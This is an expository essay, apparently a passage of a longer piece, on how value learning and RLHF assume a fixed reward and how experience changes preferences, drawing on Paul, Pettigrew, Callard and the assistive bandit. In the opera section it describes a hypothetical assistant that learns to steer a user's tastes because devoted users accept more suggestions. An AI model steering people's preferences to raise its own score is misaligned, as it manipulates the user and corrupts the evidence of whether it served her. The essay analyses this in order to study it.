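# Values discovered through experience and the assumption of a fixed reward in value learning

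## What a fixed reward assumes, and how experience changes what people want

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that learn what people want, so that designers don't have to specify everything in advance. Most of its methods represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or step, and a learning system tries to get the highest score it can. Reward learning infers this function from what people choose, do or approve of. Most of this work also makes the simplifying fixed-reward assumption, that one unchanging reward function describes what a person wants throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this assumption unrealistic, because people's preferences change and AI systems may help change them.

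People often learn what they care about only by living through something, such as a year abroad or having a first child, and the experience can also change what they care about. Philosophers call an experience transformative when it teaches a person something they could not have known without it, changes their core preferences, or both. A method that looks for one fixed reward function has to treat all of this as the person slowly revealing what they wanted from the start, which is sometimes the right description.

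### Where the assumption enters

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, a transition function that gives the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates them with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the transition function describes how the room warms and cools. The reward is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise.

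A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To maximise the sum of rewards is to find the policy $\pi$ that collects the largest total, on average, over all $H$ steps of the run:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. Since only the total counts, a good policy will choose low rewards now if they lead to higher ones later, as when the thermostat heats a freezing room through several steps that earn no reward. Unlike the states and actions, $R$ has no time index, so the same function scores every step. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning puts preferences in a fixed function outside the system's state, so nothing the system does can alter them in this formalism.

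Nobody can write down $R$ for "a helpful answer", so developers learn it from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the standard procedure, usually shortened to RLHF. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every response a hidden score $r$, so as to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

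$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2.2 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 90%. Adding ten to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, as Lambert points out, though it still dominates the part that deals with preferences.

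Both steps assume a fixed reward. Fitting the scores treats every comparison as evidence about a single $r$, regardless of when the person made it. Optimising uses that same $r$ to evaluate everything the system does afterwards.

Suppose Ruth dislikes opera. In September, she picks a film over an opera nine times in ten. She then spends a season going to the opera with an AI assistant that picks the performances, and by June she picks the opera nine times in ten. Under the formula, opera scores 2.2 below film based on her September choices and 2.2 above film based on her June choices. Fitting a single set of scores to equal numbers of choices from both months gives opera and film the same score, as if Ruth were indifferent, which she wasn't in either month. An assistant that fits the scores in September and optimises them all year will still be recommending films in June.

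Whether it is reasonable to assume a fixed reward depends on how the system is used. Lambert argues that human preferences drift constantly with experience, and may shift even while a paid annotator works through a long series of examples that RLHF treats as independent. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise criticizes RLHF for assuming that preferences are stable and uniform enough for a single global objective. Tan, Carroll and colleagues are more lenient in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think static preferences are a reasonable assumption when interactions are short and have little to do with the person's wider social life. They add that annotators mostly judge whether an answer meets set criteria, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and do not report what they want for themselves. The objection is therefore much weaker for a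 chatbot whose single answers strangers have rated, but no weaker for an assistant that works with one person for months.

An obvious repair is to make Ruth's taste part of the state, so that one fixed function gives opera a low number when she has her September taste and a high number when she has her June taste. Carroll and colleagues consider this repair and find that it doesn't settle the hard question of which taste should score which evening. The natural choice is to score each evening by the taste Ruth has that evening, but then moving her towards tastes that are easy to satisfy also becomes a way to raise the total.

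### Learning a fact and changing a preference

A fixed reward function can account for some changes of preference. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of two lottery tickets. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left one has won, and then you strongly prefer it. You always wanted a winning ticket, so the new preference is derived from an older preference and a new belief. A fundamental preference does not rest on any other preference, and fundamental preference change happens when at least one fundamental preference changes, appears or disappears.

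Ruth's case may be like the lottery ticket. Perhaps she avoided opera because she hates losing the plot, and in October she learned that the theatre projects a translation above the stage. She would then value being able to follow the plot as much as she always had, and would have changed only her belief about whether she could follow an opera.

The test for sorting cases is whether the information changed the person's preferences through something they already wanted, not just whether they learned something. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who gets a letter with news of a death and loses all taste for company. The letter conveyed a fact, but the person had no deeper preference that, combined with that fact, would justify wanting to stay at home, so the news changed them directly.

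Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some preferences must rest on no others, because a chain of justifications in a finite mind must either stop somewhere or run in a circle, and circles justify nothing. A more stubborn doubt is whether fundamental tastes change at all. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that they never do, and that apparent changes reflect new information or circumstances. They modelled the heroin addict as someone with a constant demand for "euphoria" that becomes harder to produce, and the follower of fashion as someone with a constant wish for social distinction. Similarly, they treated past listening to music as building up a stock of skill that lets the listener get more out of each hour. On that view, Ruth always wanted what music can give, but in September she did not yet have the listening skill to get it.

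Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a modeller can nearly always find such a story by describing the options finely enough, and that finding one is no reason to believe it. These stories require more and more hidden goods and extra assumptions. In the heroin case, there is also a known physical route by which the drug could alter the parts of the brain that preferences depend on. Strohmaier and Messerli grant that it is also too easy to explain any puzzling choice by saying that tastes have changed. Opera seems to be a disputed case in between, because the story about skill is quite natural there and no cause as blunt as heroin is involved.

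A reward-learning system does not draw this distinction. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would return if applied to that person now. With current techniques, the result reflects beliefs, moods, biases and whether the person has just eaten, as well as preferences. If the system is applied to Ruth again in June, it will return a new reward function whether she has changed or has only found out about the translations.

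### Three readings of one season at the opera

Set the translations aside and suppose that Ruth simply likes opera now. There are three ways to understand what happened.

**Discovery** is finding out through experience about a preference one already had. In this reading, Ruth would have enjoyed a good performance in September, but she wrongly guessed that she wouldn't, perhaps because of one dull school trip, and learned otherwise over the season. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of learning mathematically, using the example of a recommender serving someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The viewer's true reward function stays fixed. The viewer learns about it from the reward each choice brings, while the recommender sees only the choices. If the viewer's average loss from not choosing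 the best option shrinks towards zero, a recommender that takes the latest choice as its estimate of the best option does almost as well as the viewer. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the viewer likes each option from those choices alone. So even when a person's preferences are fixed, their choices may reveal little more than which option they like best.

People do explore somewhat like this. Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles and recorded their satisfaction after each choice. 61.5% of the time, those given unfamiliar styles chose something other than the option the fitted model predicted they would like best, compared with 44.7% for those given familiar styles. In the online experiment of *Preference discovery* (2025), people chose among fictitious goods whose values the experimenters had assigned beforehand.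 They learned most of their preferences, though not all, and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. Because the values were assigned, the experiment shows how people search for preferences but cannot show that a real taste for opera exists before someone has heard one. Outside such designs, the evidence that practice leads people to stable preferences is mixed, according to Ferreira and Gravel's *Revealing preference discovery*.

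**Formation** is coming to have, through experience, a preference one did not have before. In September Ruth had no liking for opera, not even a hidden one. She came to like it through the evenings out, the company and growing familiarity. The assistant may have had little to do with this, if she would have gone with a friend anyway. Or it may have influenced her, meaning that her preferences developed differently with the assistant than they would have without it. Influence can be innocent, as when an assistant that picked performances by ticket price and travel time might have turned her into an opera lover by accident.

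**Steering** is influence that a system produces because it scores better under the system's objective. Suppose the assistant is scored on how many of its suggestions Ruth accepts, and a devoted opera-goer accepts more of them than someone who is choosy about films. During training, sequences of picks that turned people into devotees scored higher, so the assistant learned to produce such sequences, starting with short, tuneful operas and suggesting the five-hour ones later. The assistant need not intend to change anyone's taste. Calling the influence steering explains why Ruth's taste changed, but the resulting taste may be as newly formed, and feel as much her own, as one that developed by chance.

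All three readings fit the same record of Ruth's choices. Under discovery, opera's true lead over film could be 2.2 all along, while Ruth's estimate of it rises from −2.2 to 2.2. Under formation, the lead itself could rise from −2.2 to 2.2. Under steering, it could rise in the same way, along a path that the assistant's objective favoured. In each case, Ruth chooses film nine times in ten in September and opera nine times in ten in June. The three readings can also give the same probabilities for every week in between, so more choices of the same kind will not show which is right.

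Other evidence might distinguish these explanations. If Ruth was discovering a taste she already had, she should have enjoyed the first good performance more than she expected to. If the taste was still forming, she probably sat through some boring weeks. Growing skill as a listener would make this difference less clear. Detecting influence requires knowing how people like her fare without the assistant, and detecting steering requires looking at what the assistant's training rewarded.

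A good assistant would behave differently under each reading. If Ruth was discovering her taste, the assistant should offer variety early and treat her refusals in September as weak evidence, because her preference in June is better informed. Tan and colleagues regard serving informed preferences as a partial solution for this kind of change, but they deny that it covers genuine value change, where the later preferences need not be any more informed or rational than the earlier ones. So if Ruth's taste was forming, her refusals were not errors to correct. The assistant had reason to ask whether she wanted to spend a season becoming someone who likes opera, and to accept a no. If the assistant steered her, her contentment in June is poor evidence that it served her well, since it earned its score by producing that contentment. The remedy in that case is to change the assistant's objective,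 and perhaps to show her again some of what she used to choose.

Carroll and colleagues reach a related conclusion with their dynamic reward model, in which a person's reward function can change over time and in response to the system. Two situations can be mathematically identical in this model and still seem to call for opposite behaviour, so the choice between those behaviours has to depend on something outside the formal description.

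The question in any such case is what there was to learn about the person before the experience. If Ruth was discovering her taste, she already had a liking for opera that she didn't know about. If her taste was still forming, there was less to learn, only that she would come to like opera if she kept going and whatever views she already had about becoming someone who likes it. An assistant could in principle have learned both of these facts in September, but neither means that she wanted opera then. An assistant would also need to know the first fact, how readily her taste would change, in order to steer her.

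## Deciding to become a parent before knowing what you will value

Unlike Ruth, who could have tried a single opera before committing to a season, people cannot try out having a child before deciding to become parents. Parenthood is also hard to reverse and often changes what the parent cares about, so philosophers who write about transformative experience often discuss it. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that people cannot rationally make this choice in the way most of them try to, by imagining life with and without a child and picking the one that looks better.

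She objects to the modern idea that you should decide whether to have children by looking inward and working out what being a parent would be like for you. She does not think it irrational to have children or to stay childless, and she allows that other grounds can support either choice. For example, people once had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, and they could reason that way without knowing what parenthood feels like.

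### Paul's argument

Decision theory tells a person to value each possible outcome of an act, multiply each value by the outcome's probability, and choose the act with the highest total:

$$EV(A) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid A)\, V(o_i)$$

Here $P(o_i \mid A)$ is the chance of outcome $o_i$ if she does $A$, and $V(o_i)$ is how much she values that outcome. Paul doesn't ask ordinary people for exact figures, and rough values will do. Her argument then runs:

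1. To choose rationally by expected value, you need at least a rough value for every outcome that matters.
2. If you are choosing by what your life would be like, the value of an outcome depends on what it is like for you to live it.
3. You cannot know what having your first child is like until you have had one.
4. So you cannot rationally give that outcome even a rough value, and you cannot rationally choose in this way, either for or against.

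The argument depends mostly on its third step. Paul supports this step with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour while living her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that before then, Mary can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, and even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how badly.

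Paul thinks a childless person is in Mary's position. Looking after a niece teaches you how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but it doesn't let you experience pregnancy, birth, the hormonal changes that new fathers also undergo, or attachment to a child of your own. You might guess the value of these experiences correctly, but only by luck. Knowing the other facts, such as the cost, isn't enough to work out whether to have a child, because what it is like to have one could outweigh them all in either direction.

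Decision theorists have rules for choosing with very little information, such as maximin, which picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. These rules don't require probabilities, but they do require values for the outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can choose steak as the safer option because she has eaten both good and bad steak and good and bad fish. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but according to Paul she has no idea how good or bad either would be.

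Parenthood may also replace some of the preferences a person would use to judge it. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, asks which "you" should count when you choose by what you care about most, the person you are now or the one the choice will create. Not knowing what parenthood is like is a problem of discovery, since there may already be a fact about how much you would enjoy it. A change in your core preferences is a problem of formation. Paul resists separating the two because she thinks that experiencing the attachment to one's own child is what changes the parent. The two problems may share that cause, but a reply can still solve one without solving the other, as some of the replies below do.

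Some people who cannot have children grieve because they believe that a child would have given them the best life they could have had. Paul accepts that, on her argument, this grief is not rational, though she adds that it is neither wrong nor blameworthy. This uncomfortable consequence is a good reason to examine her premises more closely.

Several critics think you can assign a value to an experience without knowing exactly what it would feel like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that new experiences resemble old ones, and that the resemblance gives you partial knowledge that is often enough to estimate rationally how desirable the new one would be. Sharadin (2015) likewise thinks that reasonable expectations about what an outcome would be like make the ordinary way of deciding rational. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*,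 gives the example of being mauled by a shark. She has never been mauled, and for all she knows she is the rare person who would find it ecstatic. Nobody takes that possibility seriously, and she assumes even Paul would agree that she can rationally prefer not to be mauled.

The shark case is easier than parenthood because every plausible value for being mauled is lower than the value of a day at the beach, while the plausible values for parenthood include some above and some below the value of staying childless. The shark case still shows that a person can choose rationally without knowing exactly what an experience will feel like, provided she has some idea of which values are likely.

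Friedman also doubts that decision theory causes the problem. Decision theory is a method for acting on the beliefs and preferences people have, and it doesn't require them to form those preferences by imagining anything. On one common view, utilities are only a mathematical summary of a person's preferences, so she has no separate utilities to consult when deciding what to prefer. Paul's challenge applies to people who want to use their values to work out what to prefer, as most prospective parents presumably do.

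### Treating your own utilities as unknown

Suppose Dana, who has no children, is one of them. In decision theory, the utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much she values it, and a credence is her degree of belief in something, from 0 to 1. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, accepts that Dana doesn't know the utility she would assign to being a parent. He proposes that she treat it like any other unknown. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers both the possibility that it will rain and the possibility that it won't. Dana can likewise treat "I would value parenthood at 9" as one of the ways the world might be.

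Say she values staying childless at 6. From talking to parents and reading surveys, she gives credence 0.6 to valuing parenthood at 9, credence 0.3 to valuing it at 5, and credence 0.1 to valuing it at 0. The expected utility of having a child is then

$$0.6 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 6.9$$

which is more than 6, so she should have the child. Now suppose she finds out that the parents she listened to differ from her in most other things they care about. She moves to credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total falls to 5.1, and she should stay childless.

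This sum includes no feelings, so Dana can list possible utilities without knowing what a life worth 9 to her is like, just as Mary could list the numbers she might give to red. Paul had anticipated a similar argument and replied that a prospective parent cannot reasonably narrow down either the range of utilities or their probabilities. So the disagreement is partly about how good the evidence is.

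The survey evidence is not a very good guide for a single undecided person. By the time of Paul's article, many measures showed lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home, while people whose children had left home were about as satisfied as people who had never had any. Some research found that fathers were more satisfied with life than other men, but that mothers were not more satisfied than other women. Paul calls these results mixed and controversial, and notes that nobody yet knew which personal traits predict who will be glad to have had a child. Selection is also a problem, because many of the parents surveyed had presumably wanted children, and Dana isn't sure that she does. Still, poor evidence is a reason to spread credences widely, and decision theory can work with credences like that.

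Paul's other rejoinder is about authenticity, by which she means choosing in a way that is true to yourself, after assessing your preferences from your own point of view. She imagines two women who seem to leave their own preferences out of the decision. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one only because the averages are unfavourable. Anne has always expected to be miserable as a parent, but has a child because, in her world, the averages favour it.

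Pettigrew answers that this mistakes the purpose of the statistics. A person who simply obeys her community or a moral code she doesn't share replaces her own values with someone else's. Dana looks at other parents to learn about herself, just as people take up exercise because it improved the health of others. In Pettigrew's example, 70% of a random sample from your population gave being a parent a high utility and 30% gave it a low one. You might then adopt a credence of 0.7 that you would value it highly. You would drop that credence if you learned that these people's utilities differed drastically from yours in every other sphere, but someone who was merely following the majority would not.

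Pettigrew seems to be right about Sally. Her decision looks bizarre mostly because she lets the average override everything she knows about herself. Her lifelong wish for a child is evidence about which parents she is likely to resemble, and under his method she would use that evidence. Friedman makes the related point that if someone badly wants a child and acts on that wish, it's hard to see why the decision would be alien to her, wherever the wish came from.

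But Paul has a further argument that can't be answered with better statistics. Suppose that everyone who becomes a vampire is delighted with the change. Their testimony is reliable evidence that you would be delighted too. But you would then be a creature that wants to drink blood, and you may have no reason now to care what such a creature would enjoy. Paul adds that people who have had a frontal lobotomy also seem content. If the experience produces the approval, the approval is not an independent check on the choice. Pettigrew takes this problem seriously in later work on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that make one option more likely. One test of a legitimate nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but if the nudge changes her values, she may approve of it only because of that change.

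So Dana's 9 could measure how well parenthood would satisfy what she already cares about, or it could be the rating of someone who came to care about other things by becoming a parent.

### Choosing in order to find out

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul herself proposes that a person can choose for the sake of revelation. Dana can't know what parenthood would be like, but she can know whether she wants to find out. Paul writes that if you have a child on these grounds, "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become." If Dana declines, it is because she prefers not to make that discovery. Paul later put more weight on the choice to decline. Someone who stays childless may be choosing to remain who she is, even if she believes she would be happier as a parent, and it would be paternalistic to tell her that she has failed to see what is good for her.

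Revelation gives Dana something she can evaluate today without relying on the approval of a person who doesn't exist yet. But becoming a parent, entering a convent and emigrating would each reveal a new self. If Dana has no idea what any of them is like, a desire for discovery gives her no reason to pick one over the others. Once she has some idea, she can return to Pettigrew's method.

*Choosing to be changed* raises a different objection, that wanting to find out what an experience is like is often the wrong sort of reason to choose it. Most people would be uneasy if a woman said she became pregnant only to discover what being a parent is like. They would want to hear that she wished to love and care for a child, or thought she would be a good mother. Similarly, someone who asks their partner "why did you marry me?" hopes for a better reason than curiosity. These choices affect other people,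 who can reasonably expect a justification that mentions them.

The essay recommends that people decide mainly by their practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles they endorse on reflection. Its main example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need. This gives her a strong reason to go, whatever the experience turns out to be. In the same way, someone who values family life and caring for others has reasons to become a parent, while someone who values solitude, travel and sleeping until lunchtime at weekends has reasons not to.

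This is good advice for Julia, whose commitments nearly all favour the same choice. It is less useful to people who agonise over whether to have children, since they usually care about both family life and the things it would crowd out. The essay concedes this and lets people whose commitments are evenly balanced decide on the basis of revelation.

It also faces Paul's second problem, that parenthood may change the identity Dana is consulting. *Choosing to be changed* replies that a person who cares about acting with integrity wants her decision to express what she values now, and that changes she can neither predict nor control need not count against it. That position is coherent, but it settles the conflict between Dana and the parent she might become by giving almost no say to the parent, who would be the one raising the child.

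### How much new parents change

The severity of this conflict depends partly on how much people's values change when they have a child. Researchers in Wisconsin questioned 205 first-time and 198 experienced mothers and fathers four times between the fifth month of pregnancy and twelve months after the birth. They measured attitudes to gender roles, how central work and family were to each person's identity, and how the couple divided the housework. In general, the parents became more traditional in both attitudes and behaviour. Women changed more than men, and first-time parents changed more than experienced ones.

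This study is more informative than most because it included experienced parents, who also had a new baby to look after. The extra change among first-time parents therefore probably comes from becoming a parent and not just from the workload. But the study had no childless couples for comparison, and it began after conception, so it missed any changes that happened while people were deciding whether to have a child.

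British panel data, which follow the same people over time, show that women's attitudes became more traditional after a first birth, while men's on average did not. When researchers divided the new parents by their earlier views, those who had been more progressive became considerably more traditional, and this was equally true of men and women. Those who had been conservative hardly changed. The tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average when people are measured again does not seem to explain this pattern, because it should have moved the conservatives as well.

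These are changes in attitudes to who should work and who should look after the children, and they may not reflect changes in anyone's core preferences. If the mother's leave is longer and the father's pay is higher, a couple may adjust their opinions to fit. Larger aims appear more stable than these attitudes. *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals* (Ellwood, 2021) reports a longitudinal study by Caroline Wehner and colleagues, who found that major life goals stayed relatively stable through the transition to parenthood. Even before the birth, future mothers cared less about improving their status than women who remained childless. Someone who compared the two groups only afterwards might have attributed this difference to motherhood.

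Together these findings suggest that the average new parent changes moderately and in particular areas. They give little support to Paul's statement that parenthood is personally transformative for most people, if that means replacing their core preferences. But some parents may change much more than average, and Dana doesn't know whether she would be one of them.

### Weighing the present self against the later one

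The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the problem of choosing across such a change some thirty years before Paul's book. In *Opting*, she argues that decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but has trouble with very big ones. She calls a choice opting when it is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires, it cannot be undone, the person knows both of these things, and the option she rejects remains a standard by which she later judges her life. We normally call an action rational if it serves the agent's desires, given her beliefs. Opting replaces both, so what counts as rational before the choice may not count as rational after it, and she has only her old beliefs and desires to choose with.

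In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had them. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He approved of the person he had become, though his earlier self had disapproved of becoming that person, and Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he made the right decision.

In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew answers that the decision should take both men's values into account. He came to the question through his own long decision about whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short account of the book, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values, and says he should decide using a weighted sum of the utilities that these selves assign.

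In another version of the example, Dana knows exactly how her ratings would develop. She now values time with friends more than time with family, but as a parent she would value time with family more.

| | Dana now | Dana later, living that life |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 2 | 9 |
| Childlessness | 6 | 6 |

If the present Dana has weight $a$ and the later one has the remaining $1-a$, then

$$U(\text{parenthood}) = 2a + 9(1-a) = 9 - 7a$$
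$$U(\text{childlessness}) = 6a + 6(1-a) = 6$$

Parenthood scores higher than childlessness only if $9 - 7a > 6$, which means the weight $a$ on the present Dana must be below 3/7. With equal weights, childlessness scores slightly higher, 6 to 5.5. Childlessness leads 6 to 2 if only the present Dana counts, and parenthood leads 9 to 6 if only the later Dana does.

The sum assumes that a 9 from the later Dana means as much as a 9 from the present one. If the later Dana's 9 is worth only 7 on the present scale, parenthood wins only if $a$ is below 1/5. The result may also be too sensitive to the size of the later rating. For a later rating of $M$ above 6, the threshold is $(M-6)/(M-2)$. If $M$ could be 100, parenthood would win unless the present Dana had at least 96% of the weight. Becoming a vampire would win in the same way if it produced enough rapture. Capping every self's scale at 10 would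 prevent this, because a present self with half of the weight could then never lose. But choosing the cap is itself a decision about how much influence each self should have.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, questions how anyone would get the utilities. Pettigrew's book uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method, which infers a person's utilities from her willingness to gamble. Suppose the best outcome gets 10 and the worst gets 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7.5. She therefore has to value each outcome as if it were certain.

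Randell argues that this misses part of the value of some experiences, because risk helps make them what they are. A climber who knew in advance that she would reach the top of Everest would not achieve the same thing by getting there. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and can take pride in having resisted. Redescribing the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb" doesn't restore the missing value, since a climber who is sure of that outcome also knows that she will survive. Using other people's ratings doesn't restore it either, because somebody still has to measure those in a way that includes the risk.

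The objection is weaker for parenthood than for mountaineering. Randell herself thinks that danger to one's child only takes value away. The remaining risk is that of turning into someone else. Some prospective parents may value taking that risk, which comes close to choosing for the sake of revelation. If Dana is one of them, her 2 is too low, and a better method of measurement might change the result, but it still wouldn't determine what $a$ should be.

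One way to set $a$ is by similarity, giving a later self less weight the further her values are from Dana's present ones. Pettigrew sees the appeal, since a left-wing voter who suspects she will be right-wing at seventy doesn't feel bound to vote partly on behalf of that future self. But this builds in a bias towards staying as you are. If Dana gives little weight to the parent she would become because that parent differs from her, and stays childless for that reason, Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong, especially if Dana sees nothing objectionable in the parent's values.

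Dana might consult her second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. She may now be glad that she puts friends first, or she may wish she cared more about family. But these preferences can change too. As a parent she would probably be glad to put family first, just as the man who became boring was content with himself. Appealing to even higher-order preferences raises the same problem, because those can also change.

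Weighting by time looks more neutral. If every year counts equally, and Dana expects fifty years as a parent after this one, the present year has a weight of about 0.02. Pettigrew's framework also gives weight to past selves, but even if her fifteen previous adult years all agreed with her present ratings, those ratings would have 16 years out of 66, or about 0.24, well below 3/7. Counting years this way also means that the longer a transformation lasts, the more the values it produces count towards justifying it. If someone refused a lobotomy but would live contentedly for decades after one, those decades would outweigh the refusal.

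Perhaps no compromise is necessary. Randell notes a suggestion by the philosopher Isaacs that a person's present utilities can already take her future ones into account. Dana's 2 might include her concern for how the later Dana would feel, in which case adding the later Dana's 9 would count the same satisfaction twice. On this view $a$ is 1, and the question becomes how much Dana should care now about satisfying desires she doesn't share. This is much the same question as before, but the answer now depends on something Dana can reflect on today.

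Pettigrew doesn't claim to have derived the weights. He says the framework lets people pose the difficult questions precisely, and it does. Two people who disagree about Dana can find out whether they disagree about her ratings, about how to compare the ratings, or about $a$. The designer of a recommender that can change its user's tastes has to settle the same three things, and can easily do so without noticing.

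### Acquiring a value by degrees

All of these proposals have Dana decide once and then wait to see how the decision changes her. Ullmann-Margalit noticed that people often avoid this by breaking a big choice into small, reversible ones. A couple who are unsure about marriage live together first, and an academic with an offer from a country she has never visited asks to teach there for a term. Ullmann-Margalit thinks this is reasonable where possible. It is only partly possible with a child. Dana can spend weekends looking after her nephew or move to a job with shorter hours, but having a baby is not itself a small, reversible step.

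Small steps have their own danger, which Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. A drifter makes a series of minor decisions and realizes only afterwards that together they determined the course of her life.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks a person can change gradually without drifting, because the change can be her own work. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Callard's book of that name, contrasts her with writers who picture a person deciding once to be changed, after which the change happens by itself. Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation. A self-cultivator picks up skills, habits or even desires that serve what she already values, like someone who learns Italian to get a better job, whereas an aspirant is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet have.

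To explain what reason someone could have for doing so, Callard uses her favourite example, a student who takes a music appreciation class in order to care more about classical music. She discussed it in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2018). The value of the music ought to be the student's reason, but she can't properly see that value yet, which is why she needs the class. Callard says that the student acts on a proleptic reason, one that she knows to be an imperfect version of the reason she hopes to have later. Part of this reason appeals to the person she is now, perhaps through her admiration for a friend who loves Mahler, and part of it concerns the listener she is trying to become. If she wanted only her friend's good opinion, she could stop as soon as she had it, whereas an aspirant who stopped there would feel that she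 had missed the point.

In *Aspiration*, Callard includes becoming a parent among her examples. Dana might start spending time with her nephew because she is fond of her brother and suspects she has been too impatient to see something in family life. Some Saturdays bore her, but she keeps going and begins to notice what makes the child laugh. Callard expects the old and new points of view to conflict during this period. This change differs from the vampire's because Dana takes part in it throughout and can abandon it if what she sees puts her off.

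*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, accepts that Callard has found something real but calls her theory more baffling than enlightening. It finds her aspirants strangely joyless because they respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Real music students usually enjoy some of the music from the beginning. If so, an ordinary liking that grows with practice may explain much of what Callard uses a new kind of reason to explain. Dana's fondness for her nephew would already be part of the value, not just a stand-in for it.

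Aspiration doesn't supply the missing weight $a$, and a half-grasped reason can turn out to be a mistake, as some people who leave a religious order or a doctoral programme may have found. But aspiration describes a condition that the other accounts leave out. While she is learning, Dana doesn't yet value family life as a parent would, but she isn't indifferent to it. An observer who judged what she wants by how much she enjoys each Saturday would tell her to stop. Taking her stated aim at face value would also be wrong, because it would credit her with a love of family life that she is still trying to acquire, and the observer might not notice if she never acquired it.

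## A robot that helps someone still learning what they like

Dana was still learning to care about family life. A simpler case is someone whose preferences are already settled but who hasn't yet discovered them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case mathematically. A robot tries to help such a person, learning only from the person's choices.

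A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms". Each arm pays out at random around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player has to divide the available rounds between exploring, which means trying arms to learn what they pay, and exploiting, which means playing the arm that seems best. Regret is the reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start:

$$\bar{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

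Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payout of the arm played in round $t$. Every player has some regret, since finding the best arm requires trying worse ones. With a good strategy, total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, however slowly.

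Now suppose that Omar has a kitchen robot that makes his lunch. Every day goes as follows:

1. Omar asks for a dish, going by what he has eaten before and how much he liked it.
2. The robot decides what to serve, which may be something else.
3. Omar eats it and finds out how much he likes it. The robot sees only what he asked for and what it served.

This setup is called the assistive bandit. In the related inverse bandit, the robot only watches Omar choose and tries to work out how much he likes each dish. An assisting robot can always match Omar's own performance by serving whatever he asks for. Whether the robot could do better is less obvious, since it never sees whether he enjoyed his lunches.

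### A bad first bowl of soup

Most reward learning assumes that people already know what they like and only occasionally make mistakes. Proposition 1 in Chan and colleagues' paper shows that the robot's job is easy in that case. Suppose that Omar's requests don't depend on what happened on earlier days, and that he asks for his best dish more often than any other. If the robot serves the dish he has requested most often so far, the chance that it serves a wrong one falls exponentially with time. These chances add up to a finite number, so total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the robot works. If Omar asks for soup nine times in ten and a sandwich otherwise, and soup is worth 0.3 more to him, the limit is 0.75, which is equivalent to two and a half wrong lunches.

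The same robot can do badly if Omar is still learning. Suppose his familiar cheese sandwich is always worth 0.5 to him. He has never had the noodle soup, which would be worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.8. Omar is a greedy learner, meaning he asks for whatever has been best on average so far, but he is willing to try the soup once.

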